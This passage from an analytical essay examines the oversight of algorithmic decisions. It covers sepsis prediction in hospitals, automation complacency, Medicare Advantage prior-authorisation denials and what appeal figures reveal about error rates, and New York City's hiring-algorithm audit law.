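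The results of a later survey were slightly better. ASTP, as the federal office for health information technology was then called, found that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive models in 2024, up from 66 per cent by its count for 2023. ASTP (2025) also reports that most hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias, but that fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital can therefore truthfully say that it tests its models when it has tested only one or two. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports.

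Published studies may understate how well the new sepsis model works in ordinary community hospitals, but confirming this would require tests at more of them. Large teaching hospitals have researchers who can test the model, and it did worst at Michigan and Oregon, the two sites made up only of such hospitals. Their patients are often more complicated, and sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival.

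### People as the safeguard

People tend to check an automated system less carefully as it seems more reliable, which psychologists call automation complacency. A hospital that relies on its doctors to notice an untested model's errors may therefore miss some of them. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers monitor an automated system while doing other tasks in a simulated cockpit. Those whose system was consistently reliable noticed fewer of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability.

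Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, an economist, tested a similar idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés, some alone and others with recommendations from an AI whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI, spent less time and effort on the résumés, and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

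A better system can leave more mistakes uncaught if its reviewer relaxes. In an invented example, one system makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases and an attentive reviewer catches 12, leaving eight. A better system makes only 12 mistakes, but its reviewer has relaxed and catches two, leaving ten. Careful checking takes just as much work with a better system and uncovers fewer mistakes, so the second reviewer is not necessarily lazy.

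Dell'Acqua's recruiters were doing a paid exercise, and no job depended on it. Doctors have a strong reason to stay alert, because a patient could die if they ignore a warning sign. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accuracy can lead people to check less, but weaker evidence of how much less a doctor would check.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that lawmakers rely too heavily on human oversight. He examined 41 policies that call for it. His first objection is that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect, because they often accept an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty systems seem safe. An agency can adopt software without showing that it works, and when the software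 makes a mistake, the agency can blame the employee who approved it.

American law relies on a similar safeguard for medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. One condition is that the doctor must be able to review the basis for the advice independently. The exemption leaves doctors to judge advice from software that the FDA has not reviewed.

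A nurse can examine a patient and reject a false sepsis alert, but a missed case produces no alert to prompt an examination. At Michigan, reviewing every alert would have covered the 6,128 false alarms but none of the 1,709 missed cases.

The best reply to Green is that people sometimes catch serious mistakes, especially when they have information the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child welfare tool to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff had information from the call and the family's records, so they could do this without knowing that the tool was broken.

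Human review also made a large difference in WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and that the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians' review. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

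These examples are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't remove the need for testing. Correcting one decision does not correct the software, as with the tribunal rulings on Robodebt. Green does not propose removing people from the process. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public approval. For a sepsis model, that would mean measuring both how well the model predicts sepsis and how well doctors perform with its alerts.

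### Disclosure rules and their repeal

Since January 2025, federal rules have required developers of certified records software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer, which gives hospitals some help in judging these models. The facts include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, how the developer tested it and how well it performs. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this disclosure, often called a model card, to a nutrition label. The rules have also required developers to assess and manage the tools' risks.

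Most of this is about to end. The federal office, once again called the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), proposed removing the requirements in December 2025. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the disclosure rule unchanged. ONC published its final decision on 28 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, both the disclosure and the risk management requirements end on 28 December 2026.

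ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. ONC was probably right about clinicians, but it overlooked the hospital staff who choose software and monitor its safety. Nonalgorithmic points out that some public commenters on the proposal described these staff as the cards' real readers.

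A model card might have prompted a careful buyer to ask how Epic had defined sepsis, and the answer would have revealed the problem with billing codes. But the card would not have replaced an independent test of the sepsis model, because it would mostly have repeated Epic's own results.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) says that many of the removed protections will now depend on such agreements. That suits large hospital systems with lawyers and data scientists better than small hospitals that buy whatever their records supplier offers. Small independent hospitals were already less likely to test. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says that ONC may revisit AI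 oversight in its next set of rules. It is unclear whether that would bring back any disclosure.

The rule against discrimination remains, but it addresses unequal treatment rather than poor overall accuracy. A hospital that checked only for discrimination would have no reason to stop using a model that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in every racial group.

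## Medicare Advantage denials: what appeals reveal about errors

Unlike patients whom the sepsis model missed, who had no way of finding out, American patients are told when their health insurer refuses to pay for care, and they can appeal. Insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme reverse most of the refusals that are appealed. But about nine in ten refusals never are, so the reversals don't prove that most refusals are wrong, as critics often claim they do.

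### Deciding on care in advance

Medicare is the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member, and the insurer must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers.

Traditional Medicare mostly pays for care first and checks the claims later. Medicare Advantage insurers usually require approval before expensive care begins, which is called prior authorisation. A doctor sends in a request, and the insurer decides whether the care is medically necessary. If the insurer refuses, the patient or doctor can ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer hired by the federal Medicare agency, and the patient can eventually take it to a federal judge.

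Many disputes concern post-acute care, which follows a hospital stay. A patient recovering from a fall or a stroke may go to a skilled nursing facility for nursing and therapy, or to a rehabilitation facility for more intensive therapy. Long-term acute care hospitals take patients who remain critically ill. The cheapest option is to send the patient home with visits from a nurse or therapist. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average cost in 2022 at $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. The insurer receives a fixed income per member, so it keeps most of the difference when a patient goes home.

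### nH Predict: allegations, documents and the company's answer

UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, and naviHealth, which manages post-acute care for several insurers. naviHealth's prediction tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The estimate could influence where the patient goes after leaving the hospital and when the insurer stops paying for the stay there.

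In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, the lawsuit alleges that the company let nH Predict override doctors while knowing that it had a 90 per cent error rate. The suit also alleges that the company counted on only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealing.

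naviHealth replied that the tool does not make coverage decisions. It described nH Predict as a guide that helps staff tell providers what care a patient may need, and said that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This answer would be more convincing if staff were free to ignore the guide. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. A doctor could sign every refusal under such a target and the software would still largely determine when care ended.

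Senate majority staff investigated independently of the families' account, reviewing more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. They found that UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7 per cent of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The public could see only the company's refusal rate for all types of care, which rose only slightly over the same period, from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent.

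UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its reviews during those years. In 2021 it tested a different program, which separated requests that could be approved automatically from those that needed a person. Reviews became faster and refusals increased. According to the minutes of an internal committee, refusals increased because the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval. That may be true, since a better review can properly lead to more refusals. The investigators called the pattern troubling whether software or human discretion had produced it. All three insurers told them that a person makes every final refusal on medical grounds.

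There is also reason to doubt that nH Predict explains most of the refusals. naviHealth does not use it for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, according to a company declaration that the court accepted. Yet UnitedHealthcare refused 66 per cent of requests for rehabilitation facilities in June 2024, compared with an average of 41 per cent at 16 smaller insurers, according to a letter two senators sent the company from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026).

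### What the lawsuit can settle

In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the families' legal claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed the families to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. Its plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the families say that software made them instead. The case may end without establishing how accurate nH Predict is, because the contract argument depends on who made the decisions, not on whether they were right.

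The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to give the families documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose the savings it expected from buying naviHealth and its internal AI Review Board's records on the tool. UnitedHealth objected that some requests rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court left that dispute for later. But the court refused the families the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool, because it did not think they were relevant to a contract claim. After more than two years of litigation, the families had won access to a good deal of information about nH Predict, but their experts still could not test it.

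On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would undo a price filed with a regulator. The families had argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that the defence came more than a year too late. The court also gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts. UnitedHealth filed its new answer on 4 September. The court has not yet decided whether the families can represent other members in a class action, and no court has ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its promises.

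### What the appeal figures leave open

The health research organisation KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers nationwide fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals that were appealed.

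Out of 1,000 refusals, 115 led to an appeal. Insurers reversed 93 of these and upheld 22. If every reversal corrected a mistake and the 22 upheld refusals were right, the overall error rate depends on the 885 refusals that nobody challenged. It would be about 9 per cent (93 refusals) if all of those were right, and about 98 per cent (978 refusals) if all of them were wrong. The appeal figures are consistent with any error rate in that range.

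In general, if people appeal a share a of refusals and insurers reverse a share r of those appeals, the share of wrong refusals lies between

a·r and a·r + (1 − a).

These limits differ by 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher success rate raises both limits by the same amount. The table applies the formula to all care and to three kinds of post-acute care. It uses figures for June 2024 that the health department's inspector general collected, as reported in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

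| Type of care | Share of requests refused | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Possible share of refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All care, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Rehabilitation facilities | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

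The lawsuit's 90 per cent error rate has the same weakness in a more severe form, because it is the share of challenged refusals that the company reversed. On the lawsuit's figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 refusals that nobody had checked. The true error rate could be anything from 0.2 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

The range narrows if we assume that people tend to appeal the refusals that are most clearly wrong. The refusals they don't appeal should then be wrong no more often than the ones they do, which lowers the upper limit for all care from 98 to about 81 per cent. This assumption is plausible when a doctor's office picks the cases it expects to win. It is less plausible when patients have to file the appeal themselves, because those who most need a nursing facility may be the least able to argue for one.

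### Why a reversal may not mean a mistake

Even the lower limit assumes that every reversal corrects a mistake, but some reversals may happen because the original request lacked necessary documents. Suppose a hospital requests a nursing facility stay but leaves out the therapist's notes, which show that the patient cannot get out of bed. The insurer refuses, then approves the stay after the hospital appeals and sends the notes. The refusal was reasonable given the evidence the insurer had, although the patient needed the care all along.

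Doctors are sometimes only partly to blame for missing documents. In April 2022 naviHealth told employees not to guide providers who called or give them answers to its questions about patients. An insurer has a fair reason to avoid coaching doctors in what to say, but the instruction probably made incomplete requests more common.

An insurer may also reverse a refusal on appeal to avoid independent review. A refusal that it upholds goes to the independent reviewer, and KFF points out that losing there harms the plan's star rating, the public score that Medicare gives it. If few people appeal, approving nearly all of those who do costs the insurer little. That could explain some of the very high reversal rates for nursing facilities, including UnitedHealthcare's 99.7 per cent. This explanation still reflects poorly on insurers, because one that was confident in its refusals would have less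 reason to avoid independent review.

The HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) is more careful than many critics have been. It concludes that insurers initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and that the reversals raise concerns about the denials nobody appealed, but it does not estimate how many of those were wrong.

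### Sampling refusals instead

In a 2022 review, the inspector general sampled requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. According to a summary by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 13 per cent of the refused requests for prior authorisation met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate held all year, insurers wrongly refused 84,812 requests.

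A random sample can be fairly small. If inspectors draw 250 refusals at random and find that 13 per cent are wrong, the true share is probably within about 4 percentage points of that. The roughly 470,000 appeals in 2024 left a range of almost 90 points for the true share, because patients and doctors chose which refusals to appeal.

The sample and the appeal figures together give a rough estimate of how many wrong refusals were never reversed. In 2019 people appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals, and insurers reversed a little over 80 per cent of those, which is 75 appeals and about 60 reversals per 1,000 refusals. The sample implies that 130 of every 1,000 refusals were wrong. If all 60 reversals corrected wrong refusals, about 70 wrong refusals were not reversed. Some reversals probably came from new documents rather than mistakes, in which case the number was higher.

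These numbers are approximate because the two sources may not cover exactly the same refusals. Insurers can fairly say that the 80 per cent success rate of appeals greatly exaggerates how often they are wrong, since 13 per cent of refusals were wrong. But, as their critics can fairly point out, more than half of the people wrongly refused care never had the decision reversed.

The 13 per cent figure covers every kind of care, and the inspector general found that post-acute care was among the areas where wrongful refusals were most likely, so the rate for nursing facilities may well be higher. The figure is also too old to be much use in judging nH Predict, which UnitedHealthcare says it did not use before July 2019. Because the sample included only refusals, it can't be used to check whether insurers approve care that patients don't need.

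### Who does not appeal

The patients in these cases are old and have just been in hospital. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* quotes the lawsuit's allegation that UnitedHealth counted on their "impaired conditions, lack of knowledge, and lack of resources". That is for the court to decide, but illness could well keep people from appealing. A man recovering from a stroke may be unable to read or answer the denial letter, and his daughter may be busy finding someone to look after him.

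Delay also makes it harder for members to appeal. An initial refusal delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, according to KFF. Many members pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital, so an appeal can cost money even if it succeeds. Going home at once with a few nursing visits may seem safer, but members who do so leave an unchallenged refusal in the insurer's records. A family that pays for the care itself takes on a much larger risk. The families named in the lawsuit paid around $220,000 in total.

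Figures for post-acute care suggest that money affects who appeals. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term hospital, $24,000 for one in a rehabilitation facility and $16,000 for one in a nursing facility. People appealed 36 per cent of refusals for long-term hospitals, 31 per cent for rehabilitation facilities and 18 per cent for nursing facilities. They appealed nursing facility refusals least often, even though those appeals were by far the most likely to succeed. Three types of care are too few to prove that people generally appeal more often when more money is at stake.

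Patients who don't know that software played a part in a denial can still appeal, but they are unlikely to complain about the software. They would have trouble finding out, since in July 2026 the two senators were still asking UnitedHealthcare which predictive tools it used to evaluate care. An appeal also covers only one denial, and the insurer can reverse that denial without changing whatever produced it.

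### Appeals as a guide for inspectors

Complaints help regulators choose what to inspect with little effort. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields from finance to health care. They found that because agencies have limited staff, public inspections are more likely to start from a complaint or an estimate of risk than to cover everyone. Their examples of audits by public agencies include nursing home inspections.

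Appeals pointed inspectors towards a real problem in Medicare Advantage. In 2023 advisers to Congress found that about half of the appeals to the independent reviewer concerned rehabilitation facilities. The inspector general's sample, which did not depend on appeals, had also found that post-acute care, which includes rehabilitation, was prone to wrongful refusals.

Appeal rates are a poor guide to which insurer to inspect. KFF found that members appealed 1.6 per cent of refusals at Kaiser and 19.9 per cent at CVS in 2024. A regulator that relied on these rates would inspect CVS before Kaiser. But Kaiser usually runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may settle disagreements before anyone files an appeal or may be reluctant to challenge their own organisation. A regulator can't tell which from the appeal rate alone.

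Inspection also depends on who can ask for it. According to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, the inspector general's 2026 reports on post-acute care followed a request from organisations that represent care providers. Nursing facilities lose income when insurers refuse to send them patients, and they have a trade association to speak for them. Patients benefited from the request because their interests happened to match those of the facilities. The facilities would have had no reason to complain if insurers had been approving stays that patients did not need.

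An inspector could use appeals to decide where to look first, then review a random sample of denials there to estimate how many were wrong. The 2026 reports compared denial and reversal rates across 19 insurers and found large differences, but they did not include a review of individual denials like the one in 2022, which would have been needed for a new estimate of the error rate.

### What an insurer gains when few people appeal

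At the appeal and reversal rates for June 2024, people would appeal 180 of every 1,000 refusals of a nursing facility and the insurer would reverse 171, so 829 would stand. If each of those 829 patients had 30 days of home visits instead, the insurer would save $12,743 per patient at average 2022 costs, or about $10.6 million in total. If everyone appealed and the same 95 per cent succeeded, 50 refusals would stand and the insurer would save about $0.6 million. These sums are illustrative, because insurers negotiate their own prices and some patients receive no care at home.

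CVS calculated that it saved more than $660 million in 2018 by refusing Medicare Advantage members' requests for inpatient facilities. In 2022 it set aside a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". When it tested a model designed to maximise approvals, it found that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases the company thought it should refuse.

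In December 2022 a working group at UnitedHealthcare discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals of post-acute care would be appealed and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to find refusals that are likely to be wrong and reverse them before the patient appeals. But it could also use the model to identify patients it could refuse with little risk of an appeal. This would amount to estimating q, the chance of exposure in the inspection model, separately for each patient. The Senate report documents the discussion but gives no evidence that the company used such a model to choose whom to refuse.

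Refusing requests may save money without harming patients. Prior authorisation exists partly to prevent unnecessary care, and traditional Medicare refused 22.9 per cent of the much narrower set of requests it reviewed in 2024. The Senate report itself cites research, including a study of patients with hip fractures, in which Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care and did as well or better. But those results are averages, which can look good even when thousands of patients go without care they needed.

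### What recent rules change

Since 2024, federal rules have barred Medicare Advantage insurers from applying stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare does, which gives inspectors a clear standard for judging a refusal. The Medicare agency had also accepted the inspector general's 2022 recommendations, which included updating its audits to check how insurers use clinical criteria, according to AMA's *Prior Authorization*.

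Newer rules mostly concern speed and publication. Since January 2026, insurers have had seven days instead of 14 to answer a standard request, and they must publish the shares of requests they approve, refuse and approve after appeal. The agency is also testing how to collect these figures for each type of service and expects to require them from all plans in 2027, although KFF expects it will be several years before they are available. Such figures would have shown the rise in UnitedHealthcare's refusals of post-acute care, which its overall rate hid, but not how many of those refusals were wrong.

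Another rule would have required insurers to examine how prior authorisation affects people with certain social disadvantages, even if nobody had complained. The Trump administration announced in June 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. When the inspector general recommended in 2026 that the agency find out why denials of nursing facility care are so often overturned on appeal, the agency neither agreed nor disagreed.

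Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers that reverse too many of their denials on appeal. This would encourage insurers to deny less care at the start, but also to uphold more bad denials, since they decide the first appeal themselves. The independent reviewer would catch some of those. A penalty based on a random sample of denials would avoid the problem, because an insurer could not improve its result by discouraging or rejecting appeals.

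## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: enforcement that waits for complaints

Unlike a Medicare Advantage patient, a job applicant screened out by software may never receive a decision she can appeal. In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires employers to audit some kinds of hiring software, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. But the city agency that enforces the law has mainly waited for complaints, and it has received very few.

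### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". These use machine learning, statistics or artificial intelligence to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* notes that the law does not cover spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters, or decisions about pay or dismissal.

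Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The law therefore covers an employer that gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview and a written test 30 per cent each. It does not cover an employer that uses the same software but gives the score 33 per cent and the interview 34 per cent.

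The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the agency that enforces the law, sets out an employer's main duties:

- An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website.
- The employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it uses the tool, and what the tool assesses, at least 10 business days beforehand.

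Employers hire their own auditors, and the city keeps no list of approved ones. Employers don't have to offer applicants another way to be assessed unless a different law requires it, so an applicant who objects to the software may have to apply for a job elsewhere.

The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law does not specify whether each tool, each job advertisement or each applicant counts as a separate violation.

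### The impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The law also requires these figures for combinations of sex and race, and an invented example with 400 applicants shows why.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
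|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 200 | 95 | 47.5% | 1.00 |
| All women | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.84 |
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

Comparing all Black applicants with all White applicants also gives 0.84. Only the combined figures reveal how badly Black women did.

American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough dividing line, called the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, generally treats a lower ratio as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. But it calls this a rule of thumb. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 may be able to justify its method as relevant to the job, and one with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose a lawsuit.

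Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

A good ratio also isn't evidence that the tool picks suitable people. Software that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 if enough people applied, and so would software that chose the least qualified tenth of every group. The audit tests for one kind of unfairness, so an employer who takes a good result as a sign of quality makes the same mistake as a hospital that takes accurate cost forecasts as a sign that a score measures need.

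Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, although the employer may interview only the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. If the employer then interviews the top 100, and 75 of them are men, women get interviews a third as often as men.

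### Null compliance

In late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched employers' websites and job listings for the documents the law requires. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching as a determined applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports the results for 391 employers.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
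|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The figures don't show that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law, because an employer could have published nothing for several reasons. It might not have used such software, or it might have decided that its software did not influence hiring enough for the law to cover it. It might have been waiting for an auditor. It might have emailed its notices to applicants, which the law allows, and the students would not have seen them because they did not apply for jobs. Or it might have had a bad audit and hidden it.

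Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is complying. Of the 253 employers that were advertising jobs in the city without a visible audit, anywhere from none to all could have been breaking the law.

The researchers wrote to the employers and received 26 survey responses. In 23 of them, the employer said the law did not apply. Some of these employers were probably right, but each had decided for itself, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that decision. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

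The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is a poor guide to warehouses and restaurants. But later work suggests that published audits remained rare. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies.

Wright and colleagues propose closing the gap by covering any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Both employers in the earlier example would then have the same duties. But one benefit of the current law may be that it gives employers a reason to rely less on software, and the change would remove that reason.

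### Why the published ratios look good

The 18 audit reports the students found included duplicates, because several employers had posted the same report as their software supplier. The 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference from the earlier finding comes from counting audits rather than individual ratios. The 13 earlier reports had about 30 ratios each, and the nine low ratios could have been spread across as many as nine reports. Both teams found that most individual ratios were above 0.8.

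Employers may be publishing only their good results. In interviews for a related study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8 for some group. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. Auditors sell their services to employers who worry about bias, so they have some interest in saying bias is common, but they have less reason to invent clients who broke the law. The researchers also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have been hiding the result or may have stopped using the software, and it did not reply when the researchers asked.

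Some audits used poor data. An auditor may use test data when an employer has too few past applicants, and the city has set no standards for that data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16 per cent of audit reports used test data, including some with scores from a random number generator. With enough random scores, about half of every group will score above the median, so the ratios between groups' rates will be near 1 however the real tool scores applicants.

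Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on such an audit even if none of the data came from its own applicants. Readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, women's true selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case assumption, which they consider unlikely, for each group in turn and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they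 assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is sensible because one or two people can change a small group's ratio a great deal. But Wright and colleagues found that 20 per cent of the ratios were missing because of this exclusion, mostly those of Indigenous people.

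Finally, some of the good results may be genuine. Employers and software companies have known about the four-fifths rule for decades, and they have a strong reason to adjust a tool until its impact ratios reach 0.8. The published audits aren't enough to determine how much of the pattern comes from better software and how much from missing reports.

### Why an employer might prefer not to know

An employer that publishes a low ratio gives a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence of discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fine for ignoring the law is at most $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation. A large discrimination case can cost much more.

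Invented figures show how this could affect an employer's decision. Suppose an employer sees a 20 per cent chance that an audit will produce a low ratio, and thinks publishing one would add 10 percentage points to its chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit. Complying would then cost an expected $400,000 (0.2 × 0.1 × $20 million), plus the auditor's fee. If the city has a 1 per cent chance of catching the employer and imposing the maximum fine, ignoring the law would cost an expected $5,475.

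In this example, the employer would obey the law without any increase in the maximum fine if it thought the chance of paying that fine was above 73 per cent, so the size of the maximum is not the main problem. At the minimum rate of $500 a day, though, a full year of fines comes to $182,500, and the employer would rather pay that than publish.

An employer that does not want to publish an audit is also better off not commissioning one, because a claimant's lawyer may be able to obtain the unpublished report. The inspection model predicted this deliberate ignorance, which benefits the employer because it avoids K, the added liability that comes from knowing.

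The evidence that employers reason this way is indirect. The first federal settlement over hiring software, in 2023, was for $365,000, less than the maximum yearly fine, and it concerned a system that automatically rejected all older applicants. Some employers also published audits when they had little to fear from the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that others stopped using these tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly people made the decisions instead, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

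### Wilful blindness

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact that they took care not to learn. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the United States Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. An employer might meet both conditions if it cancelled an audit after its supplier warned it about poor ratios, but not if it had never wondered about bias.

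Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, argues that this should be easier to prove now that computers can search a company's records quickly. A company had a good excuse for not knowing something that would have taken a team of archivists months to find, but failing to look seems more like a choice when a quick search would have been enough. An employer that already holds its applicants' scores, sexes and races could calculate its impact ratios in an afternoon.

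However, wilful blindness matters only where liability depends on what the defendant knew. An employer can be liable for a hiring method that puts one group at a disadvantage even if it never intended or noticed the effect. Ignorance still helps the employer in practice, because applicants without figures may never realise they have a claim.

### Safe harbours and privilege

One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects an employer from some legal consequences of what its audit reveals. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered one for audits under local laws, so an employer that obeys New York City's law may expose itself to a federal case. A safe harbour would lower K, and more employers might audit their systems.

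The main objection to a safe harbour is that an applicant rejected by biased software could lose her claim because the employer had measured and published the bias. A broad safe harbour would also reward weak audits, since an employer could gain immunity with a report based on random numbers. Lawmakers could limit the protection to employers that used real data and repaired the fault within a fixed time, but somebody would then have to check the data and the repair. As in the inspection model, even complete protection might not persuade employers to audit, because they would still have to pay for the repair.

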